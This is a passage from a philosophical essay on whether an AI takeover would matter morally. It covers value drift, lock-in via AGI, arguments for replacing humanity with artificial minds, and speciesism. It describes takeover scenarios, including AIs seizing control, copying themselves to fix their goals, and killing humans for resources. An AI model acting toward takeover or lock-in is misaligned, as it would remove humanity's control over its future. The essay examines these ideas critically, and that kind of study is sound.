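| Human future moves to 0.5, AI future stays at 0.1 | 500,200 | 100,000 | 400,200 |

Drift therefore removes the long-run stakes only if both futures converge on almost exactly the same value. Both could drift and still differ in value.

If both futures decline to nothing, as in the case that Carlsmith grants to Hanson, a takeover again destroys 400 value-years. The human future would contain only 450, so the takeover would destroy eight-ninths of its value. If people could raise the human future's limit from 0 to 0.1, they would gain about 100,000 value-years, which illustrates Carlsmith's case for steering.

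Even if the two futures fully converge, an AI takeover still matters to someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. If both move to a value of 0.5, the human future contains about 376 value-years in its first 500 years and the AI future about 124.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a general version of the convergence argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Many people think that, short of extinction, the effects of our actions now will fade away over very long periods. MacAskill points out that this would undermine the long-term case against an AI takeover, since AIs that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilization. We can call the takeover bad in the long run only if we judge that their civilization would be worse than ours, which someone who thinks such judgements are hopeless can't do. This is close to Barnett's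 position.

The same scepticism would weaken the case for preventing other kinds of extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who expects all civilizations to be equally good should therefore think that preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it seemed. If these rough guesses are right, even Barnett's asteroid would usually lead to a replacement civilization, though much later.

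### How values could stop changing

MacAskill himself doesn't expect later changes to erase all of our influence on the future, because he thinks values may eventually stop changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably, but it always settles in one slot. Until now, values have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't decide exactly what the next generation will want, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technology could remove all of these limits. The result might be lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the future stop changing for a very long time.

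In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, might make this possible. In MacAskill's retelling, a world government that wanted to keep its constitution forever could take four steps.

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
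2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the versions in use still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

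There are other routes to lock-in. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he might have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A dictator who could design people's preferences wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would never want to rebel. Lock-in might not even require a dictator. If moral views improve mainly because the young replace the old, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's moral views might stop that improvement.

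Someone could secure permanent power in stages. A government sure of staying in power for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In these examples humans choose the values, but AIs that took over could use the same methods. They could copy themselves, compare the copies with the originals and avoid dying of old age. The paperclip machine would have a strong reason to do this, since a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. In the model, if the AI future stays at 0.1 while the human future drifts down to 0.5, the difference over a million years is about 400,000 value-years, a thousand times as much as when both drift to the same limit. Expecting values to change anyway doesn't make the takeover matter less in this case, because the takeover would stop them from changing.

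Human rulers could do the same damage. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third, and he thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. So preventing a takeover would not be enough to keep a wide range of futures possible.

Hanson doubts that lock-in is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can all last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Immortality wouldn't put anyone in charge of the world either, since immortals could keep competing with one another. He thinks lock-in would require a single power that kept its values stable and imposed them everywhere. The only remotely adequate route he found was an AI that rapidly improved itself until it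 far surpassed all of humanity, and in 2022 he was sceptical that this would happen. He adds that even such a power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

The example of the aliens is weak evidence, because it covers a billion years, a thousand times as long as the period in the model. The history of firms and nations is better evidence, but no firm has ever been able to consult an exact copy of its founder, and consulting a copy of the original is how an AGI is supposed to keep its goals from drifting. That safeguard might fail too. A copy of Madison could tell us what he meant by a free press, but he would have to improvise when we asked him about chatbots. Even if he answered honestly, a few centuries of improvising could take a constitution far from where it began.

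In his essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson also questions whether all our influence must come early. He thinks there might be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. This is a good reason not to treat the first powerful AI as our only chance to have influence, but it doesn't make a takeover less worrying, because people would then no longer control the rewards.

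### The case for letting values drift

Lantz created *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. Humanity barely resists, and the player's main opponents are the Drifters, its own offspring, whose values have changed. Lantz writes that if the game has a hero, it is the Drifters, because they resist the player's single fixed goal by continuing to change. He says this came from the practical needs of game design and isn't a moral claim.

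Hanson does make a moral claim. When Grace asks him whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about, he says this seems neither feasible nor fair. We choose who we want to become, and he sees no reason why our descendants shouldn't do the same. Parents raise children to be like them but also leave some things for the children to decide. He compares controlling our descendants to people in 1960 dictating what all future computers could be like, or refusing to build any until they had thought about it for twenty years. Grace points out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted at the time.

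Whether we can control our descendants' values matters to the indifference argument, but it is harder to assess whether doing so would be fair, because the people we might treat unfairly don't exist yet. A living daughter has an interest in running her own life, but it is much less clear that a being who might never exist has a claim to start out with one set of values rather than another. Letting values drift doesn't give our descendants a choice either. A child born into a culture that has drifted into despising the weak didn't choose that culture, and will probably grow up to share its contempt.

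Hanson's concern about the dangers of control seems stronger. He fears that people will become so afraid of strange descendants that they coordinate worldwide to prevent change, never leave the solar system and slowly decay. He would prefer a future that fills a million galaxies, even though its inhabitants would be very weird by our standards. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he makes a similar objection to MacAskill's proposed "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people would work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson thinks that a central power strong enough to protect such a period might lock in values itself.

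Carlsmith takes this danger seriously. Even when he assumes that future people's values would otherwise be horrifying, he feels some discomfort about trying to control them, and he wonders what right we have to change nature's course. In the next essay of the series, he says he finds some of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, he compared efforts to stop dangerous values from arising to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

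The talk also explains why drift might be hard to stop without that kind of control. People who don't mind what their descendants value can save the resources that others use to prevent drift. Carlsmith also imagines "locust-like" beings, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so nobody could persuade them to slow down. They might outcompete anyone who saves resources to enjoy later. Hanson would not be surprised by this, since he thinks a creature willing to adapt will beat one that is loyal to its present form. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition could be really bad, and he concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the risks of tyranny and stagnation.

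A more modest kind of steering is possible. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that we shouldn't aim for a specific utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be, and locking in today's best guesses might lock in errors we can't yet see. On this view, the main aim of steering is to leave later people able to correct mistakes, including ours. That still requires some things to stay fixed, such as free speech and limits on how much power any one country can gain. In his book, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may need to lock in a few institutions to prevent a much worse lock-in.

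A person who values openness to change has a strong reason to oppose at least one kind of takeover. If the paperclip machine fixed a single goal permanently, it would do what the Drifters fight against. Lantz suggests that people who fear AI may be less worried about drift than about "black holes" in the space of values, where a civilization can get stuck forever. He observes that the worldwide ban on change that Hanson fears would be another black hole, so the two sides may fear the same kind of thing.

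Hanson also cares where values end up. Mowshowitz asks him what kind of future would make him wish that nobody had built AI. Hanson finds such judgements very hard, but says that he would be pretty disappointed by vast uniformity and hopes for something complex and interesting. He regards the paperclip machine as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary process would favour. If that forecast turned out to be wrong, he would lose something he cares about.

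Hanson has even become known for warning about drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he discusses his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* and describes how people discover by old age that even what seem to be the world's deepest values have changed. Faggella interviewed him for a series on worthy successors. The introduction to that interview, The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, describes his "stark warning" that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilizations robust. Hanson judges a culture by whether it can adapt and last, which differs from Carlsmith's standard, but both think some directions of change are worse than others.

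### Nobody controls the future now

Worrying about losing control of the future may seem odd when nobody has it. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel points out that no one ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that diseases would spread. Nobody chose the modern world either. He argues that no generation really gets to choose what comes later as long as societies face strong competition or drift at random.

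Garfinkel wants people to say more precisely what they fear from AI. He doesn't infer that they have nothing to fear, and he suggests three possibilities. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating and locking some things in.

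He illustrates the loss of personal influence with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but far less over their own lives. Someone who fears losing control over their own life would not be reassured to hear that nobody controls the course of history.

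Any of the three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity over AI to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed because of politics, not the design of the bomb.

One reply to Garfinkel was that AI might take away humanity's *potential* to control its future, which humanity can lose without ever having used it. A woman who has never left her valley still loses something when soldiers close the only road out. Another suggestion was that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity. That claim is much stronger, and Hanson's doubts that all our influence must come early count against it.

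Garfinkel also distinguishes whether the outcome will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by our values than the farming revolution did by the values of hunter-gatherers, even if neither group had much choice. Asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without further technology, he answered "certainly not". He thinks human biology creates at least a strong bias towards certain values. AI systems need not share that bias, so he sees AI as a natural focus for anyone worried about future beings with very different and bad values.

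Hunter-gatherers could not have foreseen what farming would bring. If they had known about slavery and epidemics, they would have had good reason to try to change how farming developed, and it would have been strange to tell them not to bother because no earlier generation had managed such a thing.

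## Whether an AI civilization would be as valuable

If people gradually had fewer children, everyone lived a long and comfortable life, and AIs inherited the Earth with everyone's agreement, replacing humanity would hurt nobody. Someone might still ask whether the world had become better or worse. An impartial judge, who cares equally about everyone's well-being whatever they are made of, would want to know how good the AIs' civilization was.

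The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks an AI civilization could be much better than ours. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that we should eventually bring about our own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
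2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if it changes which people those generations contain.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would produce much more well-being if we spent them on artificial beings.
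5. So once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave them our resources.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a country gets slightly richer by polluting heavily, which makes people's lives much worse two centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so these people would never have existed under a cleaner policy. They can't complain that it made them worse off, yet most of us think it was wrong. We must therefore have some reason to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good ground for thinking that this gives us reason to avoid lowering their well-being but never to raise it. Most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything.

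He does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves, and allows that people may have a right to keep having children. He claims only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

Some people think struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller replies that we could give artificial beings struggles too, and that evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. Shiller thinks it would be easier to create new beings than to repair human bodies, which nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farms. If we value humanity for the variety it adds to the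 world, he says, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

That last concession weakens step 4. If artificial beings are so efficient, and can live in places where humans can't, they would give up very little by leaving humans a planet. The argument gives us a reason to let them have most of the resources, but only a slight reason to let them take the last of ours.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't support indifference to an AI takeover. Steps 1 and 2 assume that designers decide what the artificial beings are like, but a takeover would probably mean the designers had failed to get what they wanted. Anyone Shiller convinces should care a lot about which AIs take over, because badly designed ones would waste resources that could have supported a utopia.

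### Barnett's case for neutrality

Barnett asks instead about the AIs that companies are likely to build, even if nobody manages to align them with human preferences. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers total utilitarianism, on which the best future has the most total well-being. A total utilitarian wants beings to be happy or to get what they want, and whether they share human preferences doesn't matter in itself. So Barnett thinks aligning AIs might be roughly neutral for the very long run. He still thinks it's clearly worth doing for the sake of people alive now, because AIs that shared our preferences would presumably keep us alive.

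A utilitarian might also prefer aligned AIs because they might be more likely to be conscious, or to want to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett finds neither reason strong. He argues that few humans are utilitarians, and that when people deliberately create conscious creatures other than their own children, they usually do so for food. Many people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centers full of happy minds. He expects that if humans stayed in charge, they would spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families.

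AIs that learn from human writing will pick up many of our moral ideas, and Barnett thinks they could be more utilitarian than we are. When a critic later told him that an AI civilization would probably be worth less than ours, he answered that it could as easily be worth far more as far less, and that with so little evidence either way we should suspend judgement.

### Ignorance about AI values

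Uncertainty can still favour a human future. Suppose there is a one-third chance that the AIs will feel nothing, making their civilization worthless. To match a human future on average, their civilization would have to be worth one and a half times as much if they do feel something. Barnett could argue that it would be, perhaps because there would be many more AIs than humans. But he would then be relying on a claim about what AIs will be like rather than on our ignorance.

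Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a toy model in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Suppose that a mind with human moral concepts could have any of a million sets of values, and that humanity has a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives equal weight to each of the thousand, so yours get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI picks its own *S* sets at random from the million. The chance that it picks yours is *S*/1,000,000, and if it does, it gives them a weight of 1/*S*. So the average weight it gives your values is

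*S*/1,000,000 × 1/*S* = 1/1,000,000

That is a thousand times less than an aligned AI would give them. In this model, you know nothing about which values the unaligned AI will pick, but you already know that humanity's values include yours. The same holds for utilitarianism, since some humans are utilitarians.

Barnett replied that the utilitarian aim of creating lots of good experiences is simple, unlike a lottery number, and that conscious AIs might arrive at it as easily as separate human civilizations arrived at building pyramids. He added that utilitarianism hardly existed a thousand years ago, so future humans might abandon it too. Shah answered that he would expect AIs to build fewer pyramids than humans. He thinks some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, so AIs are less likely to become utilitarians to the extent that they lack these.

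Shah's thousandfold gap depends on invented numbers, and it would shrink if training gave AIs values close to ours. Experiments could test whether training does this, but existing measurements of AI values are too unreliable to answer the question. Still, Shah is right that people who have some of the values in question start with an advantage over an AI that may not acquire them.

Another critic thought that most of the value in the future would come from beings who set out to create it. Someone who uses a computer to create the happiest minds possible would probably produce far more well-being than someone who uses it to design cars and makes it conscious by accident. If so, a small minority of altruists could create more value than everyone else. Suppose humanity is rich, and 10% of people want to create good lives while 90% want status. The 90% might bid up the price of land on Earth,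 leaving the altruists to buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself ecstatically happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as one that makes somebody else equally happy. That is true when comparing two individual AIs, but the critic pointed out that selfish beings who don't care about creating others would produce far fewer happy lives. So besides showing that most humans are not utilitarians, Barnett has to show that a comparable minority of AIs would be utilitarians, or that AIs would do as much good without trying.

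### Whether the AIs would feel anything

If AIs can't feel anything, most utilitarians will think their civilization has no value of its own. Barnett suspects that consciousness comes naturally to minds that are complex enough. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both species are conscious, consciousness has arguably evolved more than once, in very different brains. He also observes that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. Global workspace theory, for example, holds roughly that a creature is conscious of information when its brain makes that information available to many processes at once, something a computer could also do.

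If octopuses are conscious, then consciousness doesn't require a human brain. This is weaker evidence that machines could be conscious, because humans and octopuses both have nervous systems made of living cells, and both evolved to keep a vulnerable body alive, so they may share whatever consciousness requires. A language model has no such body, and we can't infer from these two animals that consciousness is possible without one.

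In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander says it would be a loss, and maybe a total loss, if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. He says that if we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But he thinks consciousness might accompany only a small part of useful information processing, in which case an AI could do everything we do without being conscious.

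Shiller says it is very reasonable to believe that we could never know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that people who reject his conclusion for this reason alone might have to accept it if we come to understand minds better. That seems right, but as long as we can't tell whether AIs feel anything, we also can't tell whether replacing ourselves with them would create a utopia or a world in which no one is conscious.

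Consciousness would not be enough to make the future good either. Animals probably evolved to feel pain because pain guides behaviour effectively. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build vast numbers of workers that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. Its civilization would then be worse than no civilization at all. Humans can be just as indifferent, as Barnett's point about meat suggests, so a human future might contain enormous suffering too. But many people campaign against factory farming, and an AI civilization would need AIs who did the equivalent.

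### How small the target is

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future could be nearly worthless even if it lacked only one of the things we care about. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90% like the person you wanted. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it over and over.

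*Cosmopolitan value* argues that this view isn't prejudice against anything that isn't human, though it can sound like it, because people who fear paperclip machines would be happy with "a weird and wonderful intergalactic civilization" of beings who weren't even organic. On this account, they and their critics disagree about what such machines would do with the universe, not about whose welfare counts. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* expects the best possible future to look unrecognizably alien, with new kinds of minds that live up to our ideals better than we do, but doesn't expect AI built with anything like current methods to produce that future by default.

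In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that concern for strangers is one of our own values. He imagines people from Earth meeting the drones of an ant queen. The drones politely say that they would love to murder the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too powerful. This confuses the humans, who assumed that sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the queen is sentient. The drones reply that such respect is peculiar to humans. Soares would be thrilled by AIs that cared about strange minds everywhere, but he thinks somebody has to work out how to make them care.

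A conscious AI might care only about its own experiences, or only about paperclips, even though an impartial person would wish it well. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AIs will fill the universe with happy beings of many kinds.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that such concern isn't automatic, but he thinks AIs may well have a little of it. Commenting on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he points out that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. AIs that cared even that much might leave humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. A trillionth could be enough for humanity to survive, but from an impartial point of view, what the AIs did with the rest would matter far more.

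Christiano also thinks Soares misunderstands people like Hanson and Sutton, who don't expect AIs to do anything as sterile as making paperclips. In his summary of their view, people and AIs will probably want different things, and it would be better for people if people got their way. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves forever to ensure that they do, because we wouldn't want that if our positions were reversed. Someone could accept all of this and still think an AI civilization would be less valuable than ours.

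How fragile value is depends on how its ingredients combine. Suppose a good future has ten equally important ingredients, and an AI civilization has only nine of them. It is worth 90% as much as a future with all ten if the ingredients add up, but nothing if they multiply. Consciousness seems to multiply, because love and discovery lose much or all of their value if nobody experiences them. Music seems to add, because a civilization without it would be poorer but could still be wonderful. So Yudkowsky's telephone number seems to be a good comparison for a few of the things we care about, but a bad one for most of the others.

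If value were as fragile as a telephone number, so that a small error could ruin the future, people should fear one another as well as AIs, because they disagree about pleasure, nature, God and freedom. Carlsmith thinks ideas like the fragility of value should deepen the discomfort that Hanson's critique points to. Anyone content with a future run by strangers on another continent already believes that value can survive a good deal of disagreement.

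### When an AI would be a good successor

In 2018, Christiano asked when an AI that wasn't trying to do what we want would still be a good successor. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. He separated it from the question of whether the AI would deserve moral concern. A spoiled, selfish boy deserves care and protection, but his parents can still have good reason not to leave him the family firm. Similarly, an AI might have feelings that matter and still do terrible things with the universe. Christiano thinks what the AI wants is much more important than what it experiences, because its wants will affect everything that comes later.

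Many people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In a passage that Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano suspects they are thinking of AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. Barnett answers that even such an AI might be conscious and enjoy its work. He doesn't see why an AI's desire for paperclips should matter less than a man's desire for a luxury watch.

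Christiano gives a deliberately far-fetched example of a promising successor. Suppose we simulated the Earth repeatedly until evolution produced an intelligent species with its own civilization. Just before these beings reached our level of technology, we would show them the real world and hand it over to them. They wouldn't be trying to do what we want, but we might wish them well and think they would have done the same for us.

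A species so generous that it handed its world to anybody who asked would fail this test, because giving it control would amount to giving control to a random stranger. We would want beings who were generous only to others who were generous in the same discerning way, and we would have to study them closely to find out whether they were. One reader objected that such successors would be good only because they shared some of our deepest values, so they would be aligned with us after all. If so, Christiano's example shows that a successor could acquire those values without anybody programming them, but not that it could be a good successor without them.

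In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander describes a future he could accept, in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past and remember humans fondly. They still make art, though it is as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In the future he fears, an unconscious paperclip machine erases all records of human history to use their atoms.

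He would want AIs to be conscious, to be many distinct individuals instead of one hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal would lead an AI to some of these interests, since even one that only makes paperclips needs physics. But human music may be a by-product of how our brains work, and training an AI solely for one purpose might remove anything like it.

Alexander doesn't expect people to avoid the problem by merging with AIs. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks merging would become pointless in the same way, probably before anyone worked out how to do it.

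He adds a condition unrelated to how rich the AIs' lives would be. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force. Similarly, he thinks that if an alien fleet came to kill us and take the Earth, we should fight back, however sophisticated the aliens were.

Faggella has tried to turn such hopes into criteria for his worthy successor, which require more than great intelligence. It should be conscious, with a range of experience at least as rich as ours, and it should have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new powers and new ways of experiencing the world. He wants successors to keep exploring because he thinks most of what is valuable may still be undiscovered.

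These criteria are more demanding than critics of successionism sometimes suggest. But it is dangerous to judge a future by how much of some quantity it contains. In another of Soares's parables, an engineer who values complexity is reassured to learn that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI then burns every human for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. The shows are extremely complex, because no two puppets ever say the same thing.

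Maximizing other quantities gives equally absurd results. Maximizing intelligence would mean welcoming a universe of unconscious chess computers, and maximizing the number of conscious beings might mean preferring a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, happier one.

Faggella's consciousness requirement rules out the puppet shows, but a civilization that kept inventing new kinds of agony could meet both of his criteria. He could also require that the experiences be good, and perhaps that the successors care about one another. But the more conditions he adds, the more his list resembles the set of values that Yudkowsky thinks designers would have to get right.

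### Why an impartial judge might keep humans

If AIs meet all these conditions and have far better lives than ours, it can seem that an impartial judge would have to want them to replace us. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point against utilitarians in 1974 with his "utility monster", a being that gets so much happiness from resources that we could maximize total happiness only by giving it everything. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong argued that a theory on which only well-being matters can still count the replacement of humanity as a loss.

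Hong first shows how hard this is. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with a hundred times as much well-being. If replacing one human with ten such beings always makes the world better, we can repeat the step until no humans remain, improving the world each time. Replacement raises both total and average well-being. It is still an improvement if we give extra weight to the worst off, because each new being is better off than the human was.

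Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off *groups*. The more well-being a group already has in total, the less an extra unit for that group adds to the goodness of the world. A simple version takes the square root of each group's total and adds the results:

value = √(humans' well-being) + √(AIs' well-being)

Suppose humans and AIs have 1,001 units of resources to share. Humans get one unit of well-being from each unit of resources, and AIs get a thousand.

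| Resources for humans | Resources for AIs | Total well-being | Value on Hong's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 1,001,000 | 1,000.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,001.0 |
| 500.5 | 500.5 | 501,000.5 | 729.8 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 | 31.6 |

On the total view, the AIs should have everything, but on Hong's view the best division leaves one unit for the humans. If the AIs took that unit, their part of the sum would rise only from 1,000 to about 1,000.5, while the humans' part would fall from 1 to 0.

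The humans survive, but their share is only about 0.1%. On Earth, that would be an area of land about the size of Nepal, but in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars it would be a hundred million stars. If Hong used logarithms instead of square roots, each group would get half, however efficient the AIs were. The theory doesn't determine which formula to use, so it doesn't determine how much humans should get. Shiller, who would allow a token number of humans, might see little difference between the square-root version and his own proposal.

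The theory also depends on how we divide people into groups. It favours replacement if everyone is a group of one, which turns it into the ordinary priority view, or if humans and AIs are one big group. Hong suggests that a group should count if belonging to it helps to explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from AIs. But he thinks we also have to rely on our judgements about who should get what, and people who favour replacement don't share his judgements.

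Splitting a population into groups can also raise the total, even when well-being falls. A single group with 1,000 units of well-being contributes √1,000, or about 31.6. If we oppress the bald people slightly, so that there are now two groups with 500 and 499 units, the sum rises to about 44.7. Oppressing people obviously doesn't improve the world, so Hong holds that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. But then, under the theory, creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. A world of humans alone is also neither better nor worse than a world that humans share with these AIs, so we can't use the theory to decide whether to create them.

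Hong admits that his view can neglect enormous numbers of people. Suppose a few royals are extremely happy and a huge population has lives barely worth living. If the formula gives little enough weight to further gains for the larger group, it can be better to create one more royal with a mediocre life than to double everyone else's well-being. Hong accepts some strange results for the sake of human survival. He starts from the judgement that we shouldn't sacrifice humanity to the utility monster, and someone like Shiller will say that this is the point in dispute. But Hong shows that a person can care only about well-being, count AIs' happiness as real, and still think the loss of humanity would make things worse.

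### Judging one successor at a time

So an impartial judge can be indifferent to a takeover only if the AIs' civilization would be about as good as the human one it replaced. Alexander's robots might meet or exceed that standard, but the puppet shows would not, and a civilization that depended on its workers' pain would be worse than an empty universe. The good and bad possibilities are very unlikely to balance exactly, and nobody has shown that they do.

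One reader suggested to Barnett that even people who value AIs as highly as humans should want to slow down and study which kinds are likely to be peaceful and kind. Barnett replied that people might use the extra time badly, for example to entrench their own biases, and that a pause would need intrusive controls and would delay medical progress. These are serious drawbacks that could outweigh the benefits of a long pause, but they don't show that whatever AIs come first will be good successors. People who keep control of AI can still hand over the world later, if they find a successor that deserves it. If they lose control and the AIs turn out to feel nothing, there may be no one left who can feel anything.

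## Whether preferring humanity is a prejudice

Suppose an AI civilization would be exactly as good as a human one, judged impartially. Many people would still want the future to be human. To justify this preference, they need a reason that doesn't depend on human lives being better, and their critics suspect that the only reason is prejudice.

Elon Musk told a California court in 2026 that Larry Page had once accused him of this prejudice. By his account, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. When Musk called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. This is only Musk's side of the story, and he told it while suing OpenAI, offering the insult as the reason OpenAI exists. The date is also uncertain.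 Accounts usually place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, which Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ego, fear and money*, but Walter Isaacson's biography puts it at a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in a 1970 leaflet about the treatment of animals. *Science and Speciesism* describes how the philosopher Peter Singer took up the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species. Singer was writing about animals that already existed and were suffering. The AIs that Page wanted to see did not exist, so they had no interests for Musk to ignore. The charge of speciesism would be much more serious if someone dismissed the pain of an existing AI because it was made of silicon.

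In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues more broadly that people who make preserving or empowering the human species the chief goal of AI policy are probably biased against artificial beings. Elsewhere he suggests testing the usual arguments for keeping the future human by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they now seem to favour an arbitrary group.

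Some arguments for preferring humanity do sound prejudiced when they are made for a smaller group. It would be chauvinistic to claim that the universe will be worse unless North American values govern it. But it is ordinary for North Americans to refuse to let a foreign power take over their continent. Few people would call Icelanders prejudiced for wanting Icelandic to survive, even if their grandchildren would be just as happy speaking English. So Barnett's test counts against the claim that human values are the best there could be, but not against people caring specially about what is theirs.

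Philosophers and other writers have defended this special concern in several ways. If premise 1 is right, a defence must also cover remote descendants who share few of our traits, or it gives us no reason to prefer them to AIs. It also matters whether a defence excludes every AI or only those with no tie to us.

### Which side are you on?

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He rejected the old belief that human beings have a special importance in the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. But he found it hardly surprising that human beings matter more *to us*. For example, if we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are like.

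Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Critics like Singer want to replace "human" with a property that seems a better basis for moral concern, such as the ability to suffer or reason. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts too, since it also matters to us. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics have brought back the cosmic scale of importance they were supposed to have given up.

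*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, objects that complex culture is a real reason to value human lives, because it would also be a reason to value animals with culture. Generality does make a difference, since we can test a general reason for consistency by applying it to new cases. But not every good reason is general. A man has good reason to visit a patient in hospital if she is his mother, whether or not she is unusually intelligent.

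Williams then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us. He suspected that people who value only reason or sentience would have to collaborate with the aliens. He thought the only question left to ask was then "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

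Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right, though he thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing our species. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that people could resist out of self-interest. As Grau points out, this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally justified.

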